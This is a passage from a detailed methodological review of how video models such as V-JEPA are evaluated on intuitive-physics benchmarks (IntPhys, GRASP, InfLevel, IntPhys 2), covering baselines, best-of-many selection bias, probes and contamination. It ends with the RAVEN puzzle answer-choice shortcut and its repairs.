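Garrido and colleagues also trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on tutorial videos and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the principles on which training made a statistically significant difference:

| Benchmark and principle | Trained | Untrained | Share of the gap between untrained and 100% that training closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% | 71% |
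| IntPhys: continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% | 72% |
| IntPhys: shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% | 66% |
| GRASP: support | 98.1% | 58.4% | 95% |
| GRASP: gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% | 44% |
| GRASP: object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% | 36% |
| GRASP: continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% | 22% |
| GRASP: inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% | 17% |
| InfLevel: continuity | 72.1% | 52.5% | 41% |

There was no significant gain on colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel.

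The untrained networks scored within two points of chance on IntPhys, as expected when videos are matched pixel for pixel. On GRASP they scored four to eight points above chance. GRASP's designers meant models to judge one video at a time, so its videos are not matched as carefully. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could pick up irrelevant features in them. V-JEPA's 62% on inertia is therefore 12 points above chance but less than eight points above the untrained networks.

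One untrained network would be an unreliable baseline and could easily give a researcher the wrong impression of the stimuli. On GRASP's support videos, the 20 networks averaged 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so some probably scored around 70% and others below 50%.

A baseline near 50% shows only that a network with random weights doesn't pick up a useful cue. The videos could still contain shortcuts, because training can make a network sensitive to much subtler regularities, including some that have nothing to do with physics.

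### Choosing the best context length

Garrido and colleagues picked the best-scoring context length (C, the number of frames the model sees before it predicts) on all three benchmarks, not only on InfLevel. They tried five lengths for each principle to find out whether the model had the necessary information at all.

This choice can raise scores by luck. GRASP has roughly 200 pairs per principle, so a guesser's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the five lengths gave independent results, a guesser's best score would average about 54%. The real effect should be smaller because the results come from the same network and the same videos.

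Two further results suggest that luck explains little of V-JEPA's performance. Its scores fell only slightly when the researchers used a context of two frames for every principle and benchmark. On IntPhys, they could avoid choosing a context length by taking the smallest error across all lengths at each starting point. This method also filters out harmless surprises, such as an object entering the scene.

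Other choices besides context length also affect a frozen model's score. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), predictions based on the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder did better on a surprise test than predictions based on its final layers. A fair comparison therefore requires trying the same number of settings for each model, or fixing the settings before the test.

### Near-perfect on pairs, much weaker on single videos

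The private test set shows how much V-JEPA's result depends on having matched videos to compare:

| Principle | V-JEPA, relative error | People, relative error | V-JEPA, absolute error | People, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 24% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 26% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 30% | 29.7% | 38% |

V-JEPA's relative errors are based on its average surprise over a video. Its absolute errors are based on its highest surprise at any moment, which worked better for single videos. With the average, its absolute errors would have been 37% to 39%.

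The reason can be seen in the development set, where an impossible object-permanence video had an average surprise only 0.0078 higher than its possible twin, when typical values were around 0.56. The averages varied more than that from video to video, with standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.016. A difference this small is enough to choose between two videos that match in every other way, but much too small to sort a mixed collection into possible and impossible. If the scores followed normal distributions, these numbers would give an absolute error of about 35%, close to the 38% on the private test.

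Scoring each video by its highest surprise also reveals a gap between visible and hidden violations. V-JEPA's absolute error was 8% to 12% when the violation was visible. When a screen hid it, the error rose to 28% for object permanence, 30% for shape constancy and 44% for continuity, the last of which is close to guessing. People also did worse on hidden events, with an error of 47% for continuity.

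Garrido and colleagues describe V-JEPA as matching or surpassing human performance. The absolute errors support this for the people in the sample, who were online workers paid $1 to rate 40 videos in about seven minutes. The relative errors are a less fair comparison, because each person rated a random selection of single videos and nobody saw the matched videos side by side. The researchers later added up the ratings within each set, and those ratings usually came from different people. Careful viewers who could compare the videos directly would probably make far fewer mistakes.

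### What disclosing the training data made possible

Because Garrido and colleagues knew and published what V-JEPA was trained on, they could test whether some part of the data was responsible for its score. The original mix combined three public collections. They retrained the smaller model on each one separately:

| Collection | Content | Result on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | About 200,000 clips of simple actions, a few seconds each | Close to chance |
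| Kinetics-710 | About 650,000 clips of activities such as kayaking or ironing, around 10 seconds each | Above chance |
| HowTo100M | About 1.2 million tutorial videos, some 15 years in total | Best of the three |

The result for Something-Something v2 matters most for the question of tuned training data. Of the three collections, it looks most like a physics test, and it includes clips of people uncovering things that resemble InfLevel's continuity videos. If that resemblance explained V-JEPA's success, this collection should have done well on its own, but the best results came from cooking lessons and other tutorials, which nobody had made to resemble a physics test.

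HowTo100M is also by far the largest collection, so the researchers trained models on smaller samples of it. A random 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, was enough for more than 70% accuracy on every IntPhys principle. Something-Something v2 contains roughly as much footage, so its size alone does not explain its poor result. The content or greater length of HowTo100M's videos must have made a difference.

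The researchers then tested what kind of variety matters by training a model on only the middle 2% of every tutorial, a total of 2,579 hours. This model did well, but not as well as models trained on fewer, complete videos. Training on many different scenes was therefore less useful than training on longer stretches of fewer scenes.

Garrido and colleagues kept the amount of computation the same in all these experiments, so every model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The smallest model saw its 128 hours of video about 2,000 times, so comparing its training to a baby's first week of life would be misleading.

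The researchers also used HowTo100M alone for most of their later experiments because it gave the best results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt would count this as a mild form of training on the test task, since the benchmark scores guided the choice of data. This choice did not affect the 98% score, which came from the original mix. Readers can allow for it because the study includes the results for all three collections.

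Disclosure also helped other researchers. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* compared the released 128-hour model with a new one trained on recordings from children's head cameras. Neither did much better than chance on the harder successor to IntPhys. Bordes and colleagues report that Cosmos, which was trained on a private collection, scored 85.4% on IntPhys, but no one outside the company could run this kind of comparison for it. Its score may reflect learned physics, or its training data may have included many similar rendered scenes.

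### What Garrido and colleagues concluded, and what remained possible

Garrido and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA shows an "understanding of intuitive physics" and that a model can acquire this understanding through a general learning method. They say this challenges the "core knowledge" hypothesis that humans are born with, or develop very early, special systems for reasoning about objects. They attribute the result to predicting codes instead of pixels, since the result held up across different model sizes, training collections and ways of hiding parts of the video.

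They also acknowledge that V-JEPA was close to chance when two objects had to interact, as in collisions, and that it could process only three or four seconds of video at a time. They do not claim that pixel prediction can never work. Cosmos's later score is a reason for that caution, because Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos with the models that predict pixels.

The evidence against tuned training data is strong, but the case against shortcuts is less complete. Detecting sudden jumps cannot explain V-JEPA's results on hidden changes, where its relative error was below 0.6% for every principle. The model must somehow connect what was there before the screen went up with what was there afterwards. But as with DINO-world's continuity score on InfLevel, it could be doing this through visual matching rather than object permanence. Matching the videos pixel for pixel does not separate these explanations,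 because under either one the model's error would be higher for the impossible video.

Xu and Cai scored models only on the place and time of the violation. On the continuity videos in the Physical Concepts set, this lowered the score of a small V-JEPA trained on children's head-camera recordings from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The score of the large V-JEPA trained on the original mix rose from about 68% to 73%. This is some further evidence for Garrido and colleagues' interpretation, although it comes from a different set of videos.

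Motion is a harder problem. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 with a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling. A real ball would stop on the platform and fall through the opening. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both with the platform and with the opening.

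A test that used only the opening would have suggested that the model had learned that unsupported objects fall. Including the platform showed that the model's error depended on the ball's motion rather than on whether that motion was possible. One explanation is that the model predicts that a moving object will keep moving. On InfLevel, the risk would be the opposite bias, a preference for objects at rest, so a designer can't assume which way such a bias will go.

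Hristov and colleagues also tried to set one threshold for calling a video impossible. It was right 81% of the time over the opening and 27% over the platform, and it wrongly rejected about 69% of all the physically possible videos. These results come from a later model and new scenes, so they do not show that the original V-JEPA passed IntPhys in this way. A simple preference for one kind of motion would also tend to cancel out within IntPhys's matched sets, but it is a more serious concern for V-JEPA's 98% score on support in GRASP, where the matching is looser.

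## New scenes, flipped videos and trained probes: three further checks on video models

V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys could mean that the model predicts hidden objects will persist, or that it responds to some peculiarity of those videos. Researchers have since tested video models on new scenes built to the same plan and on flipped and reversed copies of the old videos. They have also trained probes on the models' internal states.

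### IntPhys 2: the same plan in realistic scenes

Bordes and colleagues, from Meta, released IntPhys 2 in 2025. Like its predecessor, it uses a crossed design with four videos in each matched set. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes direction or rolls straight on. It can roll straight on only if the path is clear. The benchmark covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and other properties).

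The scenes have realistic lighting, detailed backgrounds and, at the hardest level, everyday objects such as suitcases. Something is hidden from view in every scene, often because the camera turns away or passes behind a wall. Objects can stay out of sight for longer than in IntPhys, InfLevel or GRASP.

| Split | Scenes | Videos | Answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 5 | 60 | Public | Choosing settings and checking that tiny visual changes do not alter the result |
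| Main | 253 | 1,012 | Public | Comparing models |
| Held-out | 86 | 344 | Private | Detecting contamination |

The designers deliberately kept the benchmark small. Rendering all of it took only an hour, but more versions of the same scenes would have added little variety and given developers more to train on. The designers ask developers to use the main set's labels for analysing errors, not for training. Developers can get a score on the held-out set only through Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*.

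Private labels protect well against accidental contamination but only weakly against a determined developer, who could label the held-out videos by hand. The videos are public and last about ten seconds each, so one person could watch all 344 in about an hour, and people judge 92% of them correctly. Bordes and colleagues also published a list of the scenery and objects they used, which would help anyone build similar training videos.

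The 2025 results were far below those on the original benchmark:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30% | 53.75% | 54.65% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22% | 57.51% | 56.40% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42% | 49.41% | 48.84% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40% | 53.75% | 53.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
| People | – | 96.44% | 92.44% |

The human figures come from majority votes among three raters. As on IntPhys, people had the harder task of rating one video at a time. But each rater eventually saw all four versions of a scene, so some may have compared them from memory.

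Some newer models do much better. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, cite a Center for AI Safety dashboard that lists scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Models that learn only by predicting video were still near chance in November 2026.

Outsiders cannot check whether the training data of commercial models include the main set and its public answers. A model that had memorised them should score much lower on the held-out set, but the sets are too small to reveal modest cheating. For a model that compares pairs and scores near chance, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a gap of up to about nine points could be luck. People also scored four points lower on the held-out set, so some drop is likely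 for any model.

### How much the best of a dozen runs adds

Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each column of their main-set results. For models that answer in text, the runs differed in the wording of the question and the number of frames, and some repeated the same input. As with the choice of context length on IntPhys, picking the best run raises the score even of a model that is only guessing.

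Suppose a guesser judges 1,012 independent videos. The standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,012) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The highest of twelve independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. The best of twelve guessing runs therefore averages

50% + 1.63 × 1.57 ≈ 52.6%

V-JEPA compared only 506 pairs and got 272 (53.75%) right. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the best of twelve guessing runs would average about 53.6%, almost exactly V-JEPA's score. V-JEPA 2 got 291 pairs right. The best of twelve guessing runs would do that well only about once in 200 attempts, so V-JEPA 2's score is low but probably not just luck.

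These calculations treat the items as independent, but they are not. If a model always got both pairs in a scene right or both wrong, the test would in effect have only 253 items. The standard error would rise to 3.1 points, and a guesser's best score of twelve would rise to about 55%. The crossed design can also make scores vary less. A model that always prefers the ball to roll straight on will get one pair right and one wrong in each such scene. It will score exactly 50% on those scenes in every run, so repeating the test cannot raise its score on them.

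The runs are not independent either, since the same model tends to make the same mistakes on the same videos. If the scores of any two runs correlate at r, the gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the gain, from 3.6 points to 1.8.

The published scores suggest the runs were highly correlated. The easiest part of the main set has about 50 pairs, so if twelve runs guessed independently, the best should average over 60% there. The best runs of VideoMAEv2 and Cosmos scored 46% on that part.

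Results on small groups of videos still need caution. V-JEPA's best run scored 67.65% on permanence with a moving camera, or 46 of 68 pairs, but the best of twelve attempts at random guessing would average about 60%. Bordes and colleagues warn against relying on such results.

The held-out scores avoid the problem because each model ran only once on the held-out videos, with the settings that had done best on the main set. Any luck that helped those settings on the main set does not carry over to new videos, so a model that guesses again has an expected score of 50%, no matter how many settings the researchers tried or how similar the runs were. Dependence between the held-out items still affects the margin of error, but not the expected score.

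The drawback is low precision, because the held-out set has only 172 pairs, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points. V-JEPA got 94 pairs right, eight more than half, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. The protection would also disappear if a developer submitted many runs and kept the best.

Researchers can instead fix the settings before the test. *Time-JEPA* (2026) describes such a test of the original V-JEPA on 2,048 pairs from GRASP, always with two context frames and 14 predicted frames. V-JEPA scored 50.7%, while Garrido and colleagues reported 66% for their largest model when they used the best context length for each principle.

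Choosing among five context lengths cannot explain a 15-point gap, especially since Garrido and colleagues' scores fell only slightly when they always used two frames. Other differences, such as the frame rate or the internal features compared, probably matter more. Researchers who report a score for a frozen model therefore need to describe the readout fully as well as name the model.

### Did a shortcut break, or did the task get harder?

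V-JEPA's fall from 98% to 54% would make sense if the model had relied on a cue that exists in IntPhys but not in IntPhys 2. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found such a cue in the splice between the beginning and ending of IntPhys's impossible videos. They rebuilt IntPhys as version 1.1 to remove it.

Untrained networks, which scored only about 51% on the original videos, do not detect the splice. A trained network might, but the cue's existence doesn't prove that V-JEPA used it.

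A need for more memory or better vision on IntPhys 2 could also explain the fall. V-JEPA's best setting used 16 frames at six frames per second, or less than three seconds of video. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that most of the videos are impossible to solve with such a short window. V-JEPA had the same problem with InfLevel's cups.

They looked at one of the debug scenes in more detail. V-JEPA's prediction error rose when a ball came into view and sped up. But when the ball should have reappeared from behind an obstacle, the error was no higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones. By then, almost 200 frames had passed since the relevant event.

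Cosmos may have failed even earlier, when it encoded the opening frames. When the researchers turned this encoding back into pictures, the small ball faded after a few frames, although it was still visible in the original video. Without the ball in its encoding, the model would have no basis for predicting that the ball would return.

V-JEPA did no better when Bordes and colleagues gave it longer windows of 32 and 48 frames, up to eight seconds. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because every setting scored near chance, so it was largely luck that the shortest window came first. V-JEPA 2, the only video-prediction model clearly above chance, did best with 48 frames.

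The realistic scenery is a less convincing explanation. The easiest videos have plain backgrounds and brightly coloured shapes, and V-JEPA's best score on them was 52%. With about 50 pairs, its true accuracy could be somewhat higher, but not close to 98%. V-JEPA also did better with a moving camera than with a fixed one. Long periods out of view are a more likely obstacle, because the easy videos include many of the same events as the harder ones.

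A memory limit could explain V-JEPA's drop without any shortcut, so the drop alone is weak evidence that its IntPhys score was undeserved. The splice is a more serious concern for that score. Testing V-JEPA on the repaired videos would be more informative than comparing two benchmarks that differ in many ways. Researchers could also sort the IntPhys 2 scenes by how long the object is out of sight. V-JEPA should do well on the scenes where that time is short if memory is the problem, but fail on them too if it had relied on the splice.

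### The same videos flipped and reversed

Hu and colleagues kept the old scenes and transformed the videos instead, to test their suspicion that V-JEPA responds to unusual motion rather than to impossible physics. Their three transformations preserve the motion statistics of a video but have different effects on its physics:

| Transformation | Example | Still physically possible? |
|---|---|---|
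| Left-right flip | A ball rolls left instead of right | Yes |
| Up-down flip | A dropped ball moves upwards | No, if gravity matters in the scene |
| Time reversal | A ball at rest starts to move by itself | No, if gravity or momentum matters in the scene |

A model that has learned about gravity and momentum should have a higher prediction error when a video is flipped upside down or played backwards, but not when it is flipped left to right. If the model responds only to the amount and speed of motion, its error should be similar for all three.

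V-JEPA's errors fitted the second description on GRASP but showed the opposite pattern on IntPhys. There, its error was higher for the left-right flips, which are physically harmless, but not for the other two transformations.

Neither account predicts the IntPhys result. Some IntPhys scenes may still look physically possible in reverse, as a ball rolling at a steady speed does. That could explain why V-JEPA did not respond to reversal, but not why it responded to mirror images, which is especially odd if it saw mirrored videos in training. It may have, since Xu and Cai used horizontally flipped clips when they trained their own version, closely following V-JEPA's published recipe.

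The GRASP result has other possible explanations. An up-down flip puts the floor at the top of the picture and reverses the shading, which could raise the error even if the model has learned nothing about gravity. The flip also turns downward motion into upward motion, though the speed stays the same. Time reversal is a better-controlled test because it leaves every frame unchanged.

Comparing a transformed video with the original gives less control than comparing matched pairs. Hristov and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's error also changes for reasons unrelated to physics. In 192 videos from Physion++, another benchmark of physical events, the model's average error fell when they shifted the colours of a whole clip and rose when they replaced a clip with a single repeated frame, even though nothing moved. To keep the control of matched pairs, researchers could mirror both videos of an IntPhys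 pair and check whether V-JEPA still picks out the impossible one.

Hu and colleagues presented this work as a poster at a Vision Sciences Society meeting in May 2026. Their abstract gives the direction of each result but no scores, sample sizes or margins of error. This evidence is a reason not to assume that a result on GRASP also holds on IntPhys, but it is too limited to overturn either benchmark's findings. They cautiously conclude that the results "temper" earlier claims about learning physics from video.

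### Probes trained on Minimal Video Pairs and IntPhys 2

Prediction error may also miss information that a model has. Punzo and colleagues therefore trained their three kinds of probe on six frozen models, including V-JEPA.

They used IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs, a question-answering benchmark. According to Meta FAIR, the benchmark's designers took videos from several datasets and paired them automatically. Both videos in a pair come with the same question, so a model that relies on the question alone will get no pairs right.

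Most of the models that Punzo and colleagues tested cannot read a question. They therefore kept only the items that ask whether an event is physically plausible, which left 9,886 of 54,828 entries. The procedure for each benchmark was as follows:

1. Split the items into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and keep matched videos together. For IntPhys 2, this gave 151, 51 and 51 scenes.
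2. Run the frozen model on each video and record its internal states at four depths in the network.
3. Train a separate probe on the states from each depth, using the correct labels.
4. Keep the version of the probe that does best on the validation items, and score it on the test items.

The probe that receives the full sequence of states is called a temporal attentive probe. One of its layers compares every position in the video with every other, so the probe can learn to connect the model's states from before an object disappeared with those from afterwards.

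The table compares it with the linear probe. On IntPhys 2, both possible videos in a scene must outrank both impossible ones, so chance is 16.7%. Chance on Minimal Video Pairs is 25%.

| Frozen model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
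| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video (a video generator) | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

These figures are averages over three training runs. An earlier version of the study trained each probe only once, and its IntPhys 2 results were quite different. V-JEPA 2.1 came first in that version with 66.67%, or 34 of the 51 test scenes, but averaged only 58.8% over three runs. VideoMAE rose from 58.82% to 73.9% and took first place. VideoMAEv2 rose from 15.69%, which the researchers had suspected was a training failure, to 58.8%.

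V-JEPA's top score on Minimal Video Pairs, which has almost a thousand test pairs, rose only slightly, from 94.03% to 95.0%. On IntPhys 2, with only 51 scenes, a probe that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about seven points, so the order of the models is still uncertain.

The earlier version concluded that the V-JEPA family had the most accessible information about physics. The newer version places more weight on the benchmark and the readout than on how a model was trained. Its figures also come from the best of the four depths or, for LTX-Video, the best of 40 combinations of depth and noise level. If these were chosen by their test scores, that choice would have inflated the figures too.

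### Shuffled frames, single frames and random labels

A good probe score does not show what the probe used. In the earlier version, Punzo and colleagues also tested the probes on videos with shuffled frames and on videos made of one frame repeated. Their relative drops correspond to these scores for the attentive probe:

| Frozen model and benchmark | Normal video | Shuffled frames | One frame repeated | Chance |
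|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, Minimal Video Pairs | 94.0% | 72.1% | 10.6% | 25% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, IntPhys 2 | 66.7% | 41.2% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| V-JEPA, IntPhys 2 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

The single-frame scores rule out the simplest shortcut, a visual flaw that reveals the answer in any frame. They are below chance, probably because matched videos look so alike in a single frame that the probe often gives them the same answer.

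The results for shuffled frames are harder to interpret. A drop in score may mean that the probe needs the right order of events, but it may also occur because a shuffled video is unlike anything the frozen model has seen. When the score does not drop, as for V-JEPA on IntPhys 2, the probe probably does not depend on the order. Punzo and colleagues attribute this to dataset biases and to appearance features that do not depend on order.

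A less damaging explanation is that the probe may be combining the two cues that the designers crossed, much like the hand-written program for InfLevel's cups. In the scene with the brick, it could label a video impossible if some frames show a brick in the path and others show the ball continuing straight past it. The probe would not be exploiting a flaw in the videos, but it would not need to follow the ball through time either, because this rule works with the frames in any order.

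Hristov and colleagues checked IntPhys 2 for cruder cues. They trained a linear probe on 100 simple statistics, such as colour histograms and differences between frames, and it scored 50.0% on single videos. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2's internal states scored 57.9% on the same videos, which included recoloured and darkened copies. With only the original colours, V-JEPA 2's lead shrank to about three points, which could be due to chance. The simple statistics do not reveal the answer, but a linear probe also finds little information about physics in V-JEPA 2.

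A control task tests how much a probe can learn by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the method in 2019 for probes on language models. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the probe does almost as well on arbitrary labels, its success on the real task reveals little about the model. The newer version of Punzo and colleagues' study includes a related control that trains the attentive probe on randomised labels. Such a control can expose leaks between the training and test items, but not a shortcut in the videos, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection to the shortcut as well as to the physics.

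A stricter control for a crossed design would train the probe on a rule with the same structure but no physics. For example, the probe could learn to answer "yes" when the ball is red and the brick is present, or when neither is true. If it learned this rule as easily as the physical one, its success on the physical rule would show only that the model's states contain both cues.

### Why trained and untrained readouts are not comparable

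On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA scored 53.75% when the readout was its own prediction error and 64.7% with an attentive probe. It would be wrong to conclude that the probe uncovered 11 points of hidden knowledge, because the two tests differ in several ways:

| Readout on IntPhys 2 | Trained on labelled IntPhys 2 videos? | What counts as correct | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA's prediction error (Bordes and colleagues) | No, but the answers guided the choice of settings | One pair | 50% | 53.75% |
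| Linear probe on V-JEPA 2 (Hristov and colleagues) | Yes | One video | 50% | 57.9% |
| Probes on several models (Esmati and colleagues) | Yes | One video | 50% | About 55% to 68% |
| Attentive probe on V-JEPA (Punzo and colleagues) | Yes, 604 videos | All four videos in a scene | 16.7% | 64.7% |

The scoring rule alone can change a model's score considerably. In Punzo and colleagues' earlier version, one linear probe on V-JEPA labelled 59.31% of single videos correctly, nine points above chance, and ranked all four videos correctly in 50.98% of scenes, 34 points above chance. Like IntPhys's relative error rate, ranking ignores differences in difficulty between scenes.

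A more basic difference is that a probe can learn the rule from hundreds of labelled examples in the same style as the test. Allen AI bans probes on InfLevel for this reason. Bordes and colleagues ask people not to train on the main set's labels, which would also exclude probes.

IntPhys has the same problem. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) points out that the benchmark's 15,000 training videos show only possible events, so they cannot teach a probe to tell possible events from impossible ones. Researchers have to take labelled examples from the development set, which uses up items meant for evaluation.

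Probe scores are more useful for comparing frozen models when the labels, probe and scoring rule stay the same. For example, an attentive probe trained with the same labels scored 73.9% on IntPhys 2 with VideoMAE's features but only 48.4% with LTX-Video's. The labels and a flexible probe were therefore not enough to produce the higher score, and the frozen model's features made a difference. To find out how much of VideoMAE's score comes from its training, a researcher could train the same probe on a VideoMAE network with random weights.

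## RAVEN: puzzles whose answer choices gave away the answer

Networks trained on labelled examples can also learn a shortcut from the answer choices. In RAVEN, a set of visual puzzles, the right answer was usually the choice that had the most in common with the others.

*RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of puzzles that imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the ninth panel missing. The solver picks the missing panel from eight choices, so random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time.

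A program generates the puzzles from explicit rules. It arranges simple shapes in one of seven layouts and decides how their number, position, type, size and shade vary along each row. There are four kinds of rule:

- **Constant:** the value stays the same across the row.
- **Progression:** the value rises or falls in equal steps.
- **Arithmetic:** the third value is the sum or difference of the first two.
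- **Distribute three:** every row contains the same three values in a different order.

The solver must infer the rules from the two complete rows and apply them to the last one. RAVEN contains 70,000 puzzles, 60% of them for training, so the networks in the early studies were trained on RAVEN puzzles rather than frozen.

### Finding the answer by counting

The program made most wrong choices by copying the right answer and changing one attribute. Such choices are harder to dismiss than ones that break every rule at once, but this method also gives the right answer the most in common with the other choices. The following example shows this with invented values, where size and shade are numbers on a scale.

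| Choice | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circle | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Square | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Square | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | Triangle | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Square | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Square | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | Pentagon | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | Square | 3 | 2 |
| **Most common value** | **Square (5 of 8)** | **3 (6 of 8)** | **5 (6 of 8)** |

Only choice 6, the right answer, has all three of the most common values, so a solver can find it without seeing the grid.

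This example is typical. If the program changes one attribute in k of the seven wrong choices, the right value of that attribute appears 8 − k times among the eight choices. Each altered value appears only once, because two choices with the same alteration would be identical. The right value is therefore the most common one unless k = 7, when all the wrong choices differ in the same attribute and counting doesn't help because every value appears once.

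Exam writers had known about this problem for decades. White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, showed that the answer choices in two intelligence tests for people were enough to deduce the right one. Al-Faris, Alorainy and colleagues (2010), in *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, give an example question about the immunity that the oral polio vaccine produces. Three of the five options say "active", three say "artificial" and four say "acquired". The right answer combines all three words.

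### Networks that never saw the puzzle

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) reported a partial-input test of RAVEN in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. They trained and tested two networks, ResNet and CoPINet, on the eight choices alone, without the grid. ResNet is a standard image-recognition network, and CoPINet was built to contrast the choices with one another. They then repeated the test on I-RAVEN, their repaired version of the benchmark.

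| Network | RAVEN, choices only | I-RAVEN, choices only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 71.9% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| CoPINet | 94.2% | 14.2% | 12.5% |

CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN when given the whole puzzle, above the 84.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported for people. It scored slightly higher when given only the answer choices.

The choices-only scores prove that the shortcut was available, but not that a network given the whole puzzle used it. Better evidence of its use is that CoPINet, given the whole puzzle, scored only 46.1% on I-RAVEN even after training on the repaired puzzles. That is still far above the 14.2% it scored from the choices alone, so it had learned something from the grid.

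These results still show how much a flaw in the answer choices can inflate a score. The networks tested were small ones from 2019 to 2021 that were trained on the puzzles, so the results aren't evidence of how current models reason.

### Balancing the choices with a branching tree

Hu, Ma and colleagues kept the grids and replaced the wrong choices. Their method, the attribute bisection tree, doubles the number of choices three times:

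1. Start with the right answer, for example a square of size 3 and shade 5.
2. Pick an attribute and a new value for it, such as "circle". Keep the original and add a copy with the new value, which gives two choices.
3. Pick another attribute and a new value, such as size 5. Copy both choices with that size, which gives four.
4. Do the same with a third attribute, such as shade 8, which gives eight.

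| | Size 3, shade 5 | Size 3, shade 8 | Size 5, shade 5 | Size 5, shade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Square** | Right answer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Circle** | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Every value now appears four times, so counting produces a tie on each attribute. Comparing the choices in more complicated ways doesn't help either, because every choice, right or wrong, differs from three others in one attribute, from three in two attributes and from one in all three.

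This is a crossed design, like InfLevel's cups, but applied to the answer choices. It protects against any model that only compares the choices, however capable.

The balance doesn't cover the values themselves. In a rising progression, for example, the last panel can't have the lowest value on the scale. If some values are more common in right answers than in altered ones, a network can learn to prefer them. CoPINet's 14.2% may be a trace of this. On a test split of 14,000 puzzles, the standard error of a guesser's score is

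√(0.125 × 0.875 / 14,000) ≈ 0.28 percentage points

so 14.2% is about six standard errors above chance. The cue is probably real, but it is worth less than two points.

A larger weakness is that the choices reveal which attributes matter. Every choice in the example has the same number of shapes in the same position, so the solver can ignore the rules for both. A model that works out only the shape can discard half the choices and guess among the remaining four, for an expected score of 25%. A model that works out two of the three attributes has an expected score of 50%. CoPINet's 46.1% therefore doesn't show that it can completely solve nearly half the puzzles, because a model that always solved two attributes and never the third would score slightly higher.

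### RAVEN-FAIR grows the choices at random

Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2021) proposed a different repair, RAVEN-FAIR, in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*. Their program also starts with the right answer, but it adds wrong choices one at a time, each made by copying a random existing choice, right or wrong, and changing one attribute. A wrong choice can therefore be an altered copy of another wrong choice, so the right answer no longer has to be the one most like the others.

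The right answer still has an advantage because the program can copy it at every step. At the first step it is the only choice available, at the next it is one of two, and so on. The expected number of direct copies is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7 ≈ 2.6

If each choice is linked to the one it was made from, the eight choices have seven links. Each link joins two choices, so the average is 1.75 links per choice. The right answer tends to have more links than the others. A solver that could see all the links could discard every choice with only one and guess among the rest, which would be right about 23% of the time.

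The first wrong choice also has an expected 2.6 links, one to the right answer and about 1.6 to its own copies. The links therefore don't distinguish it from the right answer, and no rule based on them alone could do better than 50%. The pattern is even less clear in practice, because two copies that change the same attribute of the same choice also differ from each other in only one attribute. In Benny and colleagues' own choices-only test, accuracy was a few points above chance.

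| | RAVEN | RAVEN-FAIR | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the program makes a wrong choice | Changes one attribute of the right answer | Changes one attribute of any existing choice | Combines two values of each of three attributes |
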